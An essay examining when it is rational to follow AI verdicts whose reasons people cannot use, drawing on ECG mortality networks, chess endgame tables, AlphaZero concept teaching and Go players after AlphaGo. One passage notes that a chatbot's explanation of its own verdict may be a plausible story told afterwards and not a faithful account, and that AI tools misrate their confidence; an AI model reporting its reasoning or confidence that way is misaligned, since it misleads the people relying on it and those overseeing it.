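# Following AI advice whose reasons people cannot understand

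## Advice that arrives as a verdict without usable reasons

People often act on advice from someone who knows more than they do. Computer systems now give such advice too, and many give only a verdict, which is a conclusion or recommendation without the evidence or reasoning behind it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) lists verdicts ranging from a restaurant tip to a refused credit card, a donor organ that goes to another patient and a denial of bail. The advisee is the person or body that receives the advice and must decide. Reasons are usable if the advisee has the time and concepts to grasp them, weigh them and apply them to new cases. Advice is verdict-only if the advisee gets the verdict but could not use the reasons even if somebody disclosed them.

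Doctors have read electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, for more than a century. In *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data*, Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2019) used nearly 1.8 million ECGs, from about 400,000 patients of an American health system, to train a neural network to predict who would die within a year. A neural network is a program whose numerical settings are adjusted automatically to fit past examples. Given one ECG from a patient who died within a year and one from a patient who did not, the network ranked the first as higher risk about 85 percent of the time. For ECGs that physicians had read as normal, the figure was 84 percent.

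Suppose the network flags a patient whose ECG looks normal. The doctor looks again and sees nothing, and other doctors would probably do no better. Raghunath and colleagues showed three cardiologists 401 pairs of normal ECGs from patients matched by age and sex. In each pair, one patient had died within a year. The cardiologists picked the right one in 55 to 68 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After studying 240 other pairs with the outcomes shown, they retook the test and scored 50 to 75 percent. The test favoured the network, since every pair came from cases it had classified correctly. Most flagged patients also survived the year, since at the study's main threshold only about 21 percent of flagged normal ECGs preceded a death in that time, against about 2 percent of unflagged ones. Musa and Musa (2026) review 13 studies of such models in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced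 electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*. They find the predictive results consistently strong but want tests on future patients before clinics rely on the models.

So the doctor has a flag that is probably more reliable than their own eye, but they cannot examine the reasons behind it. More generally, when is it rational for people to follow a system whose verdicts are more reliable than their own judgement, if they cannot get its reasons in a form they can use? And if they do follow it, who can still oversee the system and answer for the outcome?

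### Why the reasons do not arrive

Quite different obstacles can produce the same bare verdict, and publishing everything about the system removes only some of them.

The simplest reason an explanation is missing is secrecy. A company that sells risk scores to courts may keep its formula secret, so a defendant who stays in jail cannot learn what counted against him. *Data over dialogue* (2025) uses Jenna Burrell's classification to distinguish this intentional concealment from technical illiteracy, where the material is available but the reader lacks the training to understand it. Disclosure ends the concealment, and a hired expert can make up for the reader's lack of training if the material is something an expert could understand.

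Sometimes advice comes without usable reasons because the reasons are too long to follow. A weather simulation runs through billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody would finish reading them if its owners printed them all. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes this problem from restricted access because complexity affects all users equally. Disclosing the steps doesn't help, though a shorter route to the same result might. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys accepts that the opacity of simulations would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations that now need a computer.

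Reasons can also depend on concepts that people lack. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. When specialists choose which features of a brain scan a model will use, they choose ones that mean something to a psychiatrist, such as cortical thickness. When the network builds its own features, each is a weighted combination of image values that may not correspond to any clinical term. In that case, a psychiatrist could see all the numbers and still not know what they represent.

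In other cases ordinary words might explain the advice, but nobody has found them yet. Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph. Ophthalmologists cannot do this better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind the prediction as elusive, even after researchers applied heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. But one research group has published factors that it says people can use to tell the sex. In a reply to that group, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted that nobody had by then replicated the best-known network result.

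Disclosing such a network would not put its reasons into words, but research sometimes can. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports on a team led by Ziad Obermeyer at Berkeley, which trained a network on Swedish ECGs to flag people at high risk of sudden cardiac death. The team then built a second model that altered a real low-risk patient's tracing, step by step, until the first network rated it high-risk. Many of the features this revealed were familiar to cardiologists. One, a subtle slurring in one part of the recording (lead aVL), had never appeared in the medical literature, and cardiologists can learn to look for it. Obermeyer calls the proposed cause, diffuse scarring of the heart muscle, preliminary. An outside specialist thinks much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to decide who gets an implanted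 defibrillator.

The team needed that second model because a system may also be unable to report its own workings. A cardiologist who notices an odd wave can sketch it, but a network by default outputs only a risk. A chatbot will answer if asked why it recommended a drug, but the answer is further generated text. It may faithfully report what produced the verdict, or it may be a plausible story told afterwards, and the advisee cannot tell which by reading it. A system's stated confidence can also mislead. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately.

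A law that forced companies to disclose their systems would therefore help the defendant a good deal and the cardiologist hardly at all.

### Opaque to whom

Philosophers discuss much of this under the name epistemic opacity, and most of them start from Humphreys's definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all, however long X studies the process.

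An emergency doctor with four minutes to spare cannot read the forty-page guideline behind a dosing recommendation, but it is opaque to her only for now. She can read it later or ask the colleagues who wrote it. More time or expert help would not make a large network understandable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people with all the competence to understand such a machine cannot work through it, because it has too many connections. Humphreys similarly holds that, for most simulations, no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the computation.

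The phrase "in practice" matters there because Schliesser treats opacity largely as a trade-off between the value of the output and the effort needed to survey the steps in time for the decision. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which seems right for advice. But Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to accounts that trace all opacity to the limits of the person, and the network that cannot produce a sketch of what it responds to is a plausible example of opacity that begins in the system.

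Opacity and a lack of usable reasons can also occur without each other. Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know *all* its relevant elements. Few users of any instrument know them all, and he mentions a long-standing dispute over whether they need to. A cardiologist who has learned the aVL sign has a usable reason even though the network that led to it is as opaque as before. Conversely, a student could check every multiplication in a small network and still have no idea what about the patient mattered.

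### What a bare verdict adds to the advisee's evidence

Ten miners sit trapped in one of two shafts, A or B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, set out the numbers of this much-discussed case:

| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
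| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

What the rescuers *objectively* ought to do is whatever is best given all the facts; Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest thinking of what an omniscient being would advise. If the miners are in A, that is to block A. What the rescuers *subjectively* ought to do is whatever is best given the evidence they have. With even odds they ought to block neither shaft, since that saves nine for certain and blocking one saves five on average. (Hansson (2010), in *Objective or Subjective ‘Ought’?*, ties the subjective sense to what the agent believes. Evidence is the stricter test, because people can believe in an adviser on poor grounds.)

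Kolodny and MacFarlane deny that "ought" simply has these two senses. An adviser who knows where the miners are will tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He means to contradict them, which he could not do if he and they were using the word differently. This dispute is about the meaning of a word, so both standards still apply, and an act can be the best one on the facts but reckless on the evidence.

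Now suppose the adviser is a machine whose screen shows only "block shaft A". This may well be the objectively best action, but the rescuers learn only that the machine named A, and nothing about the rock, the water or where the miners were working that morning. How useful this is depends on r, the probability that the machine names the right shaft. If the odds were even beforehand and the machine is equally reliable for both shafts, Bayes's rule makes the probability that the miners are in A exactly r. Blocking A then saves 10r miners on average, which is more than the nine saved by leaving both shafts open only if r is above 0.9. A machine that is right four times in five does far better than the rescuers' guesswork, but they should still leave both shafts open. If r is below one half, as it might be with an adviser who wishes the miners harm, the message is evidence that the miners are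 in shaft B. The message does not include r, so the rescuers have to get it from another source.

In a variant of the case, Kolodny and MacFarlane's adviser does not know where the miners are but understands hydrology. He works out that if the rescuers block neither shaft, a clay wall will collapse and send all the water into B, whereas blocking A guarantees that nine survive wherever the miners are. His advice is also "block shaft A". Rescuers who get only those words cannot tell him from the adviser who knows the miners' location. They may conclude that the miners are in A and send the winch there, but the advice does not support that conclusion and the miners may be in B. Even when advice is good, people need the reasons for it to work out what else follows and make their next decision.

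The doctor with the flagged ECG is in much the same position. The flagged patient's risk of death is roughly ten times that of a patient with an unflagged normal tracing. But the network predicts death from any cause, so the doctor does not learn whether to worry about the heart's rhythm, a tumour or something else, and cannot choose a treatment based on the flag. The obvious use for the flag is to prompt more tests. Obermeyer recommends using his own system this way, and adds that doctors who do so need not believe the AI at all.

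### How reliance on a human expert differs

Human experts also give verdicts without reasons, and nobody checks everything they are told. *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* describes how teams turn a space telescope's raw data into images through a sequence of tasks, each of which depends on the integrity of the one before. The groups involved depend on one another, but they can ask the person or group that carried out each task. Humphreys accepts the parallel between computation and this kind of divided labour, but he thinks the sources of opacity are very different.

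A patient who takes a cardiologist's word is relying on more than her word alone. The cardiologist can usually teach a student to see the same sign, and she can answer questions about how sure she is or what she would advise if the patient were twenty years younger. A colleague can also read the same tracing and disagree. The survey by Raghunath and colleagues in effect tested whether cardiologists could learn from the network's verdicts and whether they could check them as second readers. The 240 worked examples taught the cardiologists little. They mostly could not confirm or refute the network's findings, and nobody could question the network about them.

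Doctors cannot always explain how they know something either, so the difference between them and AI is one of degree. But a doctor who cannot explain a judgment has colleagues with the same training who can examine the same patient. Schliesser stresses that people often cannot see into each other's minds or their own. He concludes that at the research frontier, someone very skilled has to check answers that come without steps people can follow, and he expects this checking to become harder and more expensive as AI uses up the easy problems.

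People disagree about how to handle such advice, and their views fall roughly into four groups. Some think people can learn much of what a system has picked up from data, and would teach it to them, as Go players have tried to teach themselves since AlphaGo's startling move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016. Others argue that a long and honestly tested record of correct verdicts justifies following the next one, whether or not anybody can explain it. A third group holds that anyone who must make a decision or live under it is owed reasons they can assess, however accurate the advice is. The fourth group would check the answer, often using a certificate (something supplied with an answer that lets a weaker party verify it), even when no one can follow how the machine reached it, as with computer proofs too long to read.

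## The view that machine knowledge can be taught: evidence from chess and Go

People who want to teach what machines have learned accept that much machine advice now comes without usable reasons, but they doubt that this has to last. Human experts often cannot explain how they do what they do, and apprentices still learn from them. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, argue that the more complex a mental skill is, the more of it an expert holds as intuition and cannot state. Masters pass on such skills mostly through a carefully ordered series of examples. If that is right, people may still be able to learn from a network whose workings nobody can put into words.

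Board games are a good way to test whether people can learn what machines know. In a chess ending with only a few pieces, a computer can work out the right answer exactly, so researchers can measure how much of it a person has learned. A doctor, by contrast, may have to wait a year to find out whether a warning was correct.

### The human window

Donald Michie, one of the founders of British AI research, worried about this problem from the 1970s on. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) describe two opposite ways for a program to reach a correct answer. It can store all the answers beforehand and look them up, which takes a lot of memory and almost no calculation. Or it can store only the rules and work out the consequences each time, which takes little memory and a lot of calculation. In chess, the second method means searching through moves, replies and replies to those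 replies.

By Michie and Johnston's figures, a person doing intellectual work makes about 18 mental discriminations a second and can keep about seven items in short-term memory. A person could not follow a search through a million positions at that rate. They could look up a move in a giant table, but they would not learn from the entry what the move was for. Michie used the term "human window" for the narrow band between these extremes, where both the amount of reasoning and the way the program stores its knowledge are on a human scale.

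Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, turn the idea into two tests for a method. It is human-executable if a person could carry it out, and human-intelligible if a person could see why it works. A lookup table printed like a telephone directory is executable but not intelligible. An instruction to search every line of play to the end is intelligible, because it adds little to the rules of chess, but it is not executable, because a player loses track after a few layers of moves. A method that passes both tests falls within the human window. Such a program might split an endgame into stages, give each stage a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only as far as the next goal.

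Michie and Johnston thought designers would have to sacrifice some performance to build such a program, but that this was worthwhile because computers keep getting cheaper and human labour does not. Van Emden and Vellino are more optimistic, at least in theory. They consider both pure search and a complete table wasteful, because a little extra memory saves a search a lot of calculation, and a little extra calculation makes a table much smaller. The best program for the cheapest computer that could play the ending would therefore combine the two, and would be close to the versions that use ideas a chess player would recognise. But they concede that this requires an idealised market. Even the cheapest real computer now has room for the entire table, so economy alone is unlikely to push designers towards the human window.

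Michie and Johnston thought opacity was dangerous where a person is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. If an automatic control system does something that looks odd, it may have broken down, or it may have found something better than its supervisors would have thought of. Without an explanation, they cannot tell which. Michie and Johnston did not object to opacity everywhere, since a manager has little reason to look inside a program that schedules jobs better than the manager could.

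The Dutch steel company Hoogovens ran into this problem in the 1970s, in a case that van Emden and Vellino retell. In one of its mills, a hot slab of steel passed through a series of rollers that had to turn at successively higher speeds, and errors in those speeds could cause extremely costly stoppages. The company replaced its human operators with a computer, but the results were unsatisfactory, so it brought the operators back to supervise the computer and override it if necessary. The operators could not make sense of what the line was doing under computer control, and they were tempted to intervene when the computer was controlling it more accurately than they could. They learned to stand back, but then failed to intervene when they needed to.

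Printing out everything the machine does would not have solved this. Michie and Johnston say that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a flood of alarms, meter readings and print-outs led the operators to make more mistakes. They wanted systems whose decisions people could both examine and reject, and they thought society might one day refuse to certify important systems that failed this standard.

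### A table with every answer and no ideas

Michie's favourite example of a system outside the window came from Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories. In 1977 Thompson presented a program that played the ending of king and queen against king and rook perfectly. It relied on a table of about four million positions. A computer can build such a table by working backwards from checkmate:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with each side to move.
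2. Mark every position in which the queen's side has given checkmate.
3. Mark every position in which the queen's side is to move and can reach a marked position. One good move is enough.
4. Mark every position in which the rook's side is to move and every legal move leads to a marked position. Here no defence works.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round adds no new positions. The queen's side cannot force a win from any position that remains unmarked.

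The computer also records the distance to mate, *d*(*p*), which is the number of single moves left from position *p* if both sides play perfectly. At checkmate, *d*(*p*) = 0. When the queen's side is to move, *d*(*p*) is one more than the *smallest* distance among the marked positions it can reach, because it tries to win as quickly as possible. When the rook's side is to move in a lost position, *d*(*p*) is one more than the *largest* distance it can reach, because it tries to delay mate. The program can then play perfectly just by comparing these distances.

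At a conference in Toronto, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side of a queen-against-rook ending against his program, which took its moves from a table. The queen's side can win from almost every starting position, and masters can ordinarily beat any human defender, but Berliner and Day repeatedly failed. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending because the rook seems to need the king's protection. The program often separated them because, according to the table, doing so delayed defeat longest. The masters wanted to know what the strategy was, but neither Thompson nor the program could explain it beyond the fact that the moves were in the table.

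Thompson could have shown them any entry in the table and proved it correct with the tree of every possible reply down to checkmate. But they could not have learned from the tree what to aim for in the next position. Michie and Johnston compare such tables to written words, which Socrates complained give the same answer however often people ask what they mean.

The games in Toronto show that people do not automatically learn from a perfect source of answers. They might still have been able to learn the ending, because nobody had yet tried to turn the table into lessons.

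### Roycroft and the two bishops

A harder ending gave a better test of how much a person could learn. Thompson computed a table for king and two bishops against king and knight, with about 250 million positions and wins that take up to 66 moves. A. J. Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending with the aim of mastering it, and researchers then tested his play. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he could not master all of it but had achieved at least partial mastery.

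Their summary gives no score and does not describe how well Roycroft played the ending before studying it. He was already an expert, so the result does not show how much of his skill came from studying the ending.

Michie and Hayes-Michie next turned to an ending that they considered even less accessible to the human brain, king and two bishops against king and queen. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the table and asked them to divide it into phases of play. The grandmasters had every correct move in front of them and only had to say what the moves were for. Three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the other ten, but they may have had other reasons for not replying, so their silence proves little. Still, the response gives no sign that experts can easily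 find the ideas in a perfect line of play by looking at it.

Michie's group hoped that software could find the ideas instead. The report praises two programs by Stephen Muggleton, DUCE and CIGOL, which invented intermediate concepts to organise raw data. The long-term aim was a system that could work out concepts in a field too complex for unaided human experts and then teach those concepts to the experts.

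In 1988, Michie proposed a standard for judging machine learning systems. Machine learning is *weak* if a program's predictions improve with more data. It is *strong* if the program can also state in symbols what it has learned. It is *ultra-strong* if the program can teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who have studied only the data. This comparison makes the test demanding, because a pupil who improves after a lesson might have improved as much by practising alone.

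Muggleton and colleagues tried to meet this standard decades later. In a 2018 paper on ultra-strong machine learning, they reported that participants could not learn a certain relational concept from examples on their own, but could apply it correctly when given a definition that a program had learned. A 2021 follow-up using simple two-player games found that people taught the program's theory did significantly better than self-taught players if the theory stayed within limits on what a person can take in and work through, and significantly worse if it exceeded them. Michie's worry about machines outside the human window seems to apply to their explanations too. But these tasks were small and simple, so the results don't show whether top experts can learn something that no human knew before.

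### What AlphaZero might have to teach

An endgame table needs no general ideas because it can list every case. No computer can do that for the whole of chess, which has around 10^50 legal positions by an estimate that van Emden and Vellino cite. A program that plays the whole game well must therefore have a more compact way to tell good positions from bad ones. The best theoretical argument for the teaching view is that a system that can handle cases it has never seen must have picked up some regularities, and people can sometimes learn regularities. However, these could be regularities that no human brain can use.

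DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Its neural network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the likely continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They found many strong correspondences, although nobody had put those concepts there. AlphaZero and human players therefore share some concepts. But people already know these, so the case for teaching depends more on whether they can learn the rest of what AlphaZero knows.

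In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tried to find more of AlphaZero's knowledge and teach it to grandmasters. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared later (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). This work remains the most direct test of the view that machine knowledge can be taught.

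**Finding the concepts.** When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be written as a vector *z*. Schut and colleagues look for another vector, *v*, that acts as a measuring device: multiplying *v* and *z* entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a concept is present. They do not decide beforehand what the concept should be. They compare a line of play that AlphaZero's search rates highly with lines that it rates lower, and require that

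*v* · *z*(better line) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line)

at the corresponding points in the lines. Many vectors may satisfy these conditions. From among them they choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring plus and minus signs, which tends to leave most entries at zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, a type that computers can solve without getting stuck at a solution that is merely the best in its neighbourhood. The result is a direction inside the network that may correspond to something like "this plan works here". It comes without a name, and it may mean nothing at all.

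To test whether another program can learn a candidate concept, Schut and colleagues train a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that score highly for that concept. They then check whether it chooses the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind. They also train the weaker version on random positions, and discard the concept if the chosen positions don't help more than the random ones. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

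**Testing whether the concepts are new.** A teachable concept might be one that every grandmaster already knows. Schut and colleagues therefore compare the patterns that appear in the network when it processes human games with those when it processes AlphaZero's own games. They keep a concept if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct it better. This filter removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every thousand candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

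Four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the selected concepts. They then studied further examples along with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
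| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

### How much the four grandmasters show

All four players improved, even though they are among the strongest in the world and had already studied chess for decades, much of that time with computers. They probably still had a lot to learn from AlphaZero, but it was not obvious that anyone could teach it to them in a few sessions. Their improvement is evidence that machine knowledge can be taught.

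But the study tested only four players on a small number of puzzles. The percentages fit twelve puzzles per phase for each of the first three players and sixteen for the fourth. If so, the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before, and the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If nobody had learned anything and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four improved. The result is suggestive, but most researchers would want stronger evidence before relying on it.

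The puzzles changed between phases, so the grandmasters could not improve by remembering the answers. Improving required them to carry something over to new cases, which is part of what makes reasons usable. But the third set might have been easier, and with so few puzzles, two or three easy ones could account for much of a player's gain.

The experiment apparently had no control group of grandmasters, so the players may have learned about the test itself. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may notice that the answer is often a strange-looking quiet move and start to look for one. That would raise the score without teaching any particular concept. A fair comparison would give other grandmasters the same amount of time with AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the student program but not for the people, so the human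 part of the experiment is incomplete by Michie's ultra-strong standard.

A smaller problem is that the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is probably close to skill in these positions but not identical to it. The answers in an endgame table are proven correct. AlphaZero's moves are not, although it plays much better than any human. A grandmaster who found an equally good alternative would have scored nothing for it.

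The largest gap in the evidence comes from the teachability filter, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidate vectors. Many of these probably never represented anything, since an automatic search for directions in a large network is bound to turn up some meaningless ones. Others may be real knowledge that the student program could not learn from the examples it received. The filter does not distinguish between the two, so the figure does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. Passing the filter also does not guarantee that people can learn a concept, because the student is another version of AlphaZero and processes positions in the same way. Schut and colleagues describe one concept that the grandmasters learned and one that they did not.

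The experiment supports the claim that some machine knowledge is new to experts and that they can learn it. It cannot establish the broader claim that better teaching would convey most of what machines cannot yet convey, because its design does not allow an estimate of how much machine knowledge people can be taught overall.

Still, the comparison with the cardiologists is encouraging. They learned very little from 240 worked examples, while the grandmasters seem to have learned something from far fewer. The tasks are too different for the scores to be compared directly, but one likely reason for the gap is the kind of example each group saw. The cardiologists saw which patient had died and had to guess what in the tracing mattered. The grandmasters saw examples that a program had already grouped by concept, along with the moves that showed where each idea led. Obermeyer's group did something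 similar for the heart when it altered a tracing step by step until a slurred wave stood out. Perhaps the cardiologists in the earlier study failed to learn because they received only verdicts and outcomes that nobody had turned into a lesson.

### Go players after move 37

Go offers a much larger test, because thousands of players began studying with superhuman programs at about the same time. The best-known machine idea in Go is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which startled commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make the same move. The program could estimate how unusual its move was but could not explain it to a human player. Schut and colleagues use move 37 as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

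A settled professional verdict on that one move is hard to find, but professionals' view of the programs in general is clearer. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that, after thousands of years of human effort, computers had shown that people were completely wrong, and that perhaps no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". He may also have overrated the program, which was itself far from perfect play. A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from games against itself, beat that version 89–11.

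Professionals then changed how they played. Researchers replayed 300 years of human games and found that the players' moves increasingly matched those an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public.

Move quality improved too. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, reports a study by Choi and colleagues of individual decisions in Go games. Move quality had been fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Within a year, quality rose by more than half a percentage point, and in less than two years it levelled off at about two percentage points above the old level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

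Players might have improved after the new programs arrived for another reason, such as better training or a stronger generation of players. Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment that helps to rule this out. Some Korean professionals were in the army and had no access to the programs. According to *Computers and chess masters*, these players did not improve significantly, unlike their peers who could study with AI. They provide a human comparison group, which the AlphaZero study lacked. The comparison is imperfect, since military life may affect a player's game in other ways, and a real change can be too small to reach significance. Even so, the result makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

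*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the possibility that players copy AI solutions and pass them on to each other. If so, Go players could improve a good deal without ever learning the reasons for the machine's moves. A professional who memorises an opening from a program can use it until the opponent plays something unexpected, but then needs to know what the moves were for.

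Another finding by Shin and colleagues, from 2023, is often taken as evidence of real understanding. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* says they found a remarkable increase in opening innovation, along with better moves, in human games between 2018 and 2021. *Computers and chess masters* adds that novelty and the quality of decisions rose together, and suggests that AI enabled players to devise unexplored strategies. This may be right, but a move that is new in human play can still be a copy if the player first saw it on a program's screen, so the finding doesn't show that players became more original compared with their computers. To distinguish originality from copying, researchers would need to test players on positions that neither they nor their programs had studied, much as Schut and colleagues did in chess.

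I would not define "learning" too strictly here, because copying and understanding often go together. Players can try one variation after another in a Go program and see how its estimate changes, which gives them far more information than a single evaluation. A student who copies a move, tries the alternatives and sees each one fail may learn a reason for the move, even if no one writes it down.

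Even so, the best programs remain far stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and no higher than 3,900 for any human. If the standard formula holds over such a large difference, a player rated 3,900 would score about one point in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero. People have found ways to beat some superhuman Go programs by exploiting their blind spots, but not by playing better Go in general. After years of studying with such programs, the best human players have learned only part of what makes the programs strong.

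### Where teaching is likely to work

Games are an unusually favorable test of this view. Players get a clear result within hours, can replay any position as often as they like, and can ask a program about thousands of alternatives. The pupils in these studies had also already studied their game for much of their lives. A doctor with a flagged tracing usually has none of these advantages. The outcome may take a year to appear, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done with a different treatment. A language model could perhaps make up for some of this by explaining itself in words, but only if the explanation accurately reflected its reasoning.

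Teaching also has to happen before the decision. It makes most sense when the same kind of judgement comes up often, since a cardiologist who spends a month learning a new sign can use it for twenty years. It makes less sense for a single urgent choice, or when the system improves so quickly that the lesson is soon out of date. Ke Jie, for example, had barely begun to learn from one version of AlphaGo when a stronger version beat that one decisively.

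The evidence therefore supports teaching most strongly as a long-term policy. It gives good reason to look for concepts before concluding that people cannot learn what a system knows, and to fund that search where a mistake would be serious or where people are supposed to supervise the machine. It is less help to someone who has to act on the system's advice now. Berliner and Day could not have learned the table's methods that afternoon in Toronto, but they could have won every game by playing the best moves for the queen's side, which Thompson's table also held, even without understanding them.

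## The view that a proven record is enough

Berliner and Day had an unusually good reason to copy Thompson's table, because a computer had proved every entry correct. A hospital that buys a neural network gets, at best, a track record that compares the system's past verdicts with what turned out to be true. Supporters of the second view think a good enough record can replace the missing reasons. In their view, if honest measurement shows that a system has done better than the advisee on many similar cases, the advisee should follow it even if nobody can explain the verdict.

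Supporters of this view think reasons matter to a decision-maker mainly because having them makes a correct decision more likely. They think a proven record measures that likelihood directly.

### Medicine that works before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex John London defends this view with examples from medicine. He grants that it makes sense to demand reasons from structural engineers. They know which loads a bridge must bear and how its materials behave, so they can work out beforehand whether it will stand and explain their choices to the people who will use it. Doctors rarely know the causes of disease that well. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

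London traces the point to Aristotle, who noticed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with only theory. A healer who knows from experience that eating chicken keeps people healthy is more useful than a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Oncologists also had a plausible but false theory for treating advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. In a large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol to try to prevent it. They developed cancer more often than those who did not take the supplements, and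 the investigators stopped the trial early. In all these cases, doctors could have given patients reasons they understood, but those reasons were wrong.

London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation wherever knowledge of causes is incomplete. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system only because doctors can follow its reasoning, some patients will get an avoidable wrong diagnosis. He calls a blanket preference for such systems "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some other benefit that makes up for this harm.

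The comparison with lithium has a weakness, because trials of lithium show what happens to patients who take it, while a network's record may show only that the patients it flags die more often. A doctor cannot tell from that how to treat them. London accepts this and discusses an example. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared several ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital data, because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could safely go home would have put asthmatics in danger. Caruana's group therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

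London concludes instead that the network correctly predicted who dies *under the usual care*, and that the mistake would have been to use those predictions to answer a different question. He wants regulators to approve each system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would have to find out where its accuracy drops and compare it with standard care in trials on new patients, and hospitals would have to keep auditing it while they used it.

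These rules are sensible, but the asthma case supports London less than he suggests. Caruana's group learned of the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, contained a rule about asthma that they could read. The network would have scored well on more records from the same hospitals, because the asthmatics in them had also received intensive care. A trial on new patients might have revealed the danger, but only after the hospital had sent some of them home.

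### What makes a process reliable

The philosophical basis for this view is Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which he set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Goldman later compared such a process to an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup made by luck on a bad machine gives little reason to expect a second.

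Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They want to answer a sceptical argument. To justify a result, the argument runs, a person must have access to every step that led to it and be able to check them all. Nobody can do this for a large simulation, so nobody is justified in believing what it shows. Durán and Formanek reply with a principle adapted from Goldman:

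*If S's belief in p at time t results from m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief in p at t is justified.*

Here S is a person and p is a claim about the simulation's results, such as "these results are accurate enough for their intended use".

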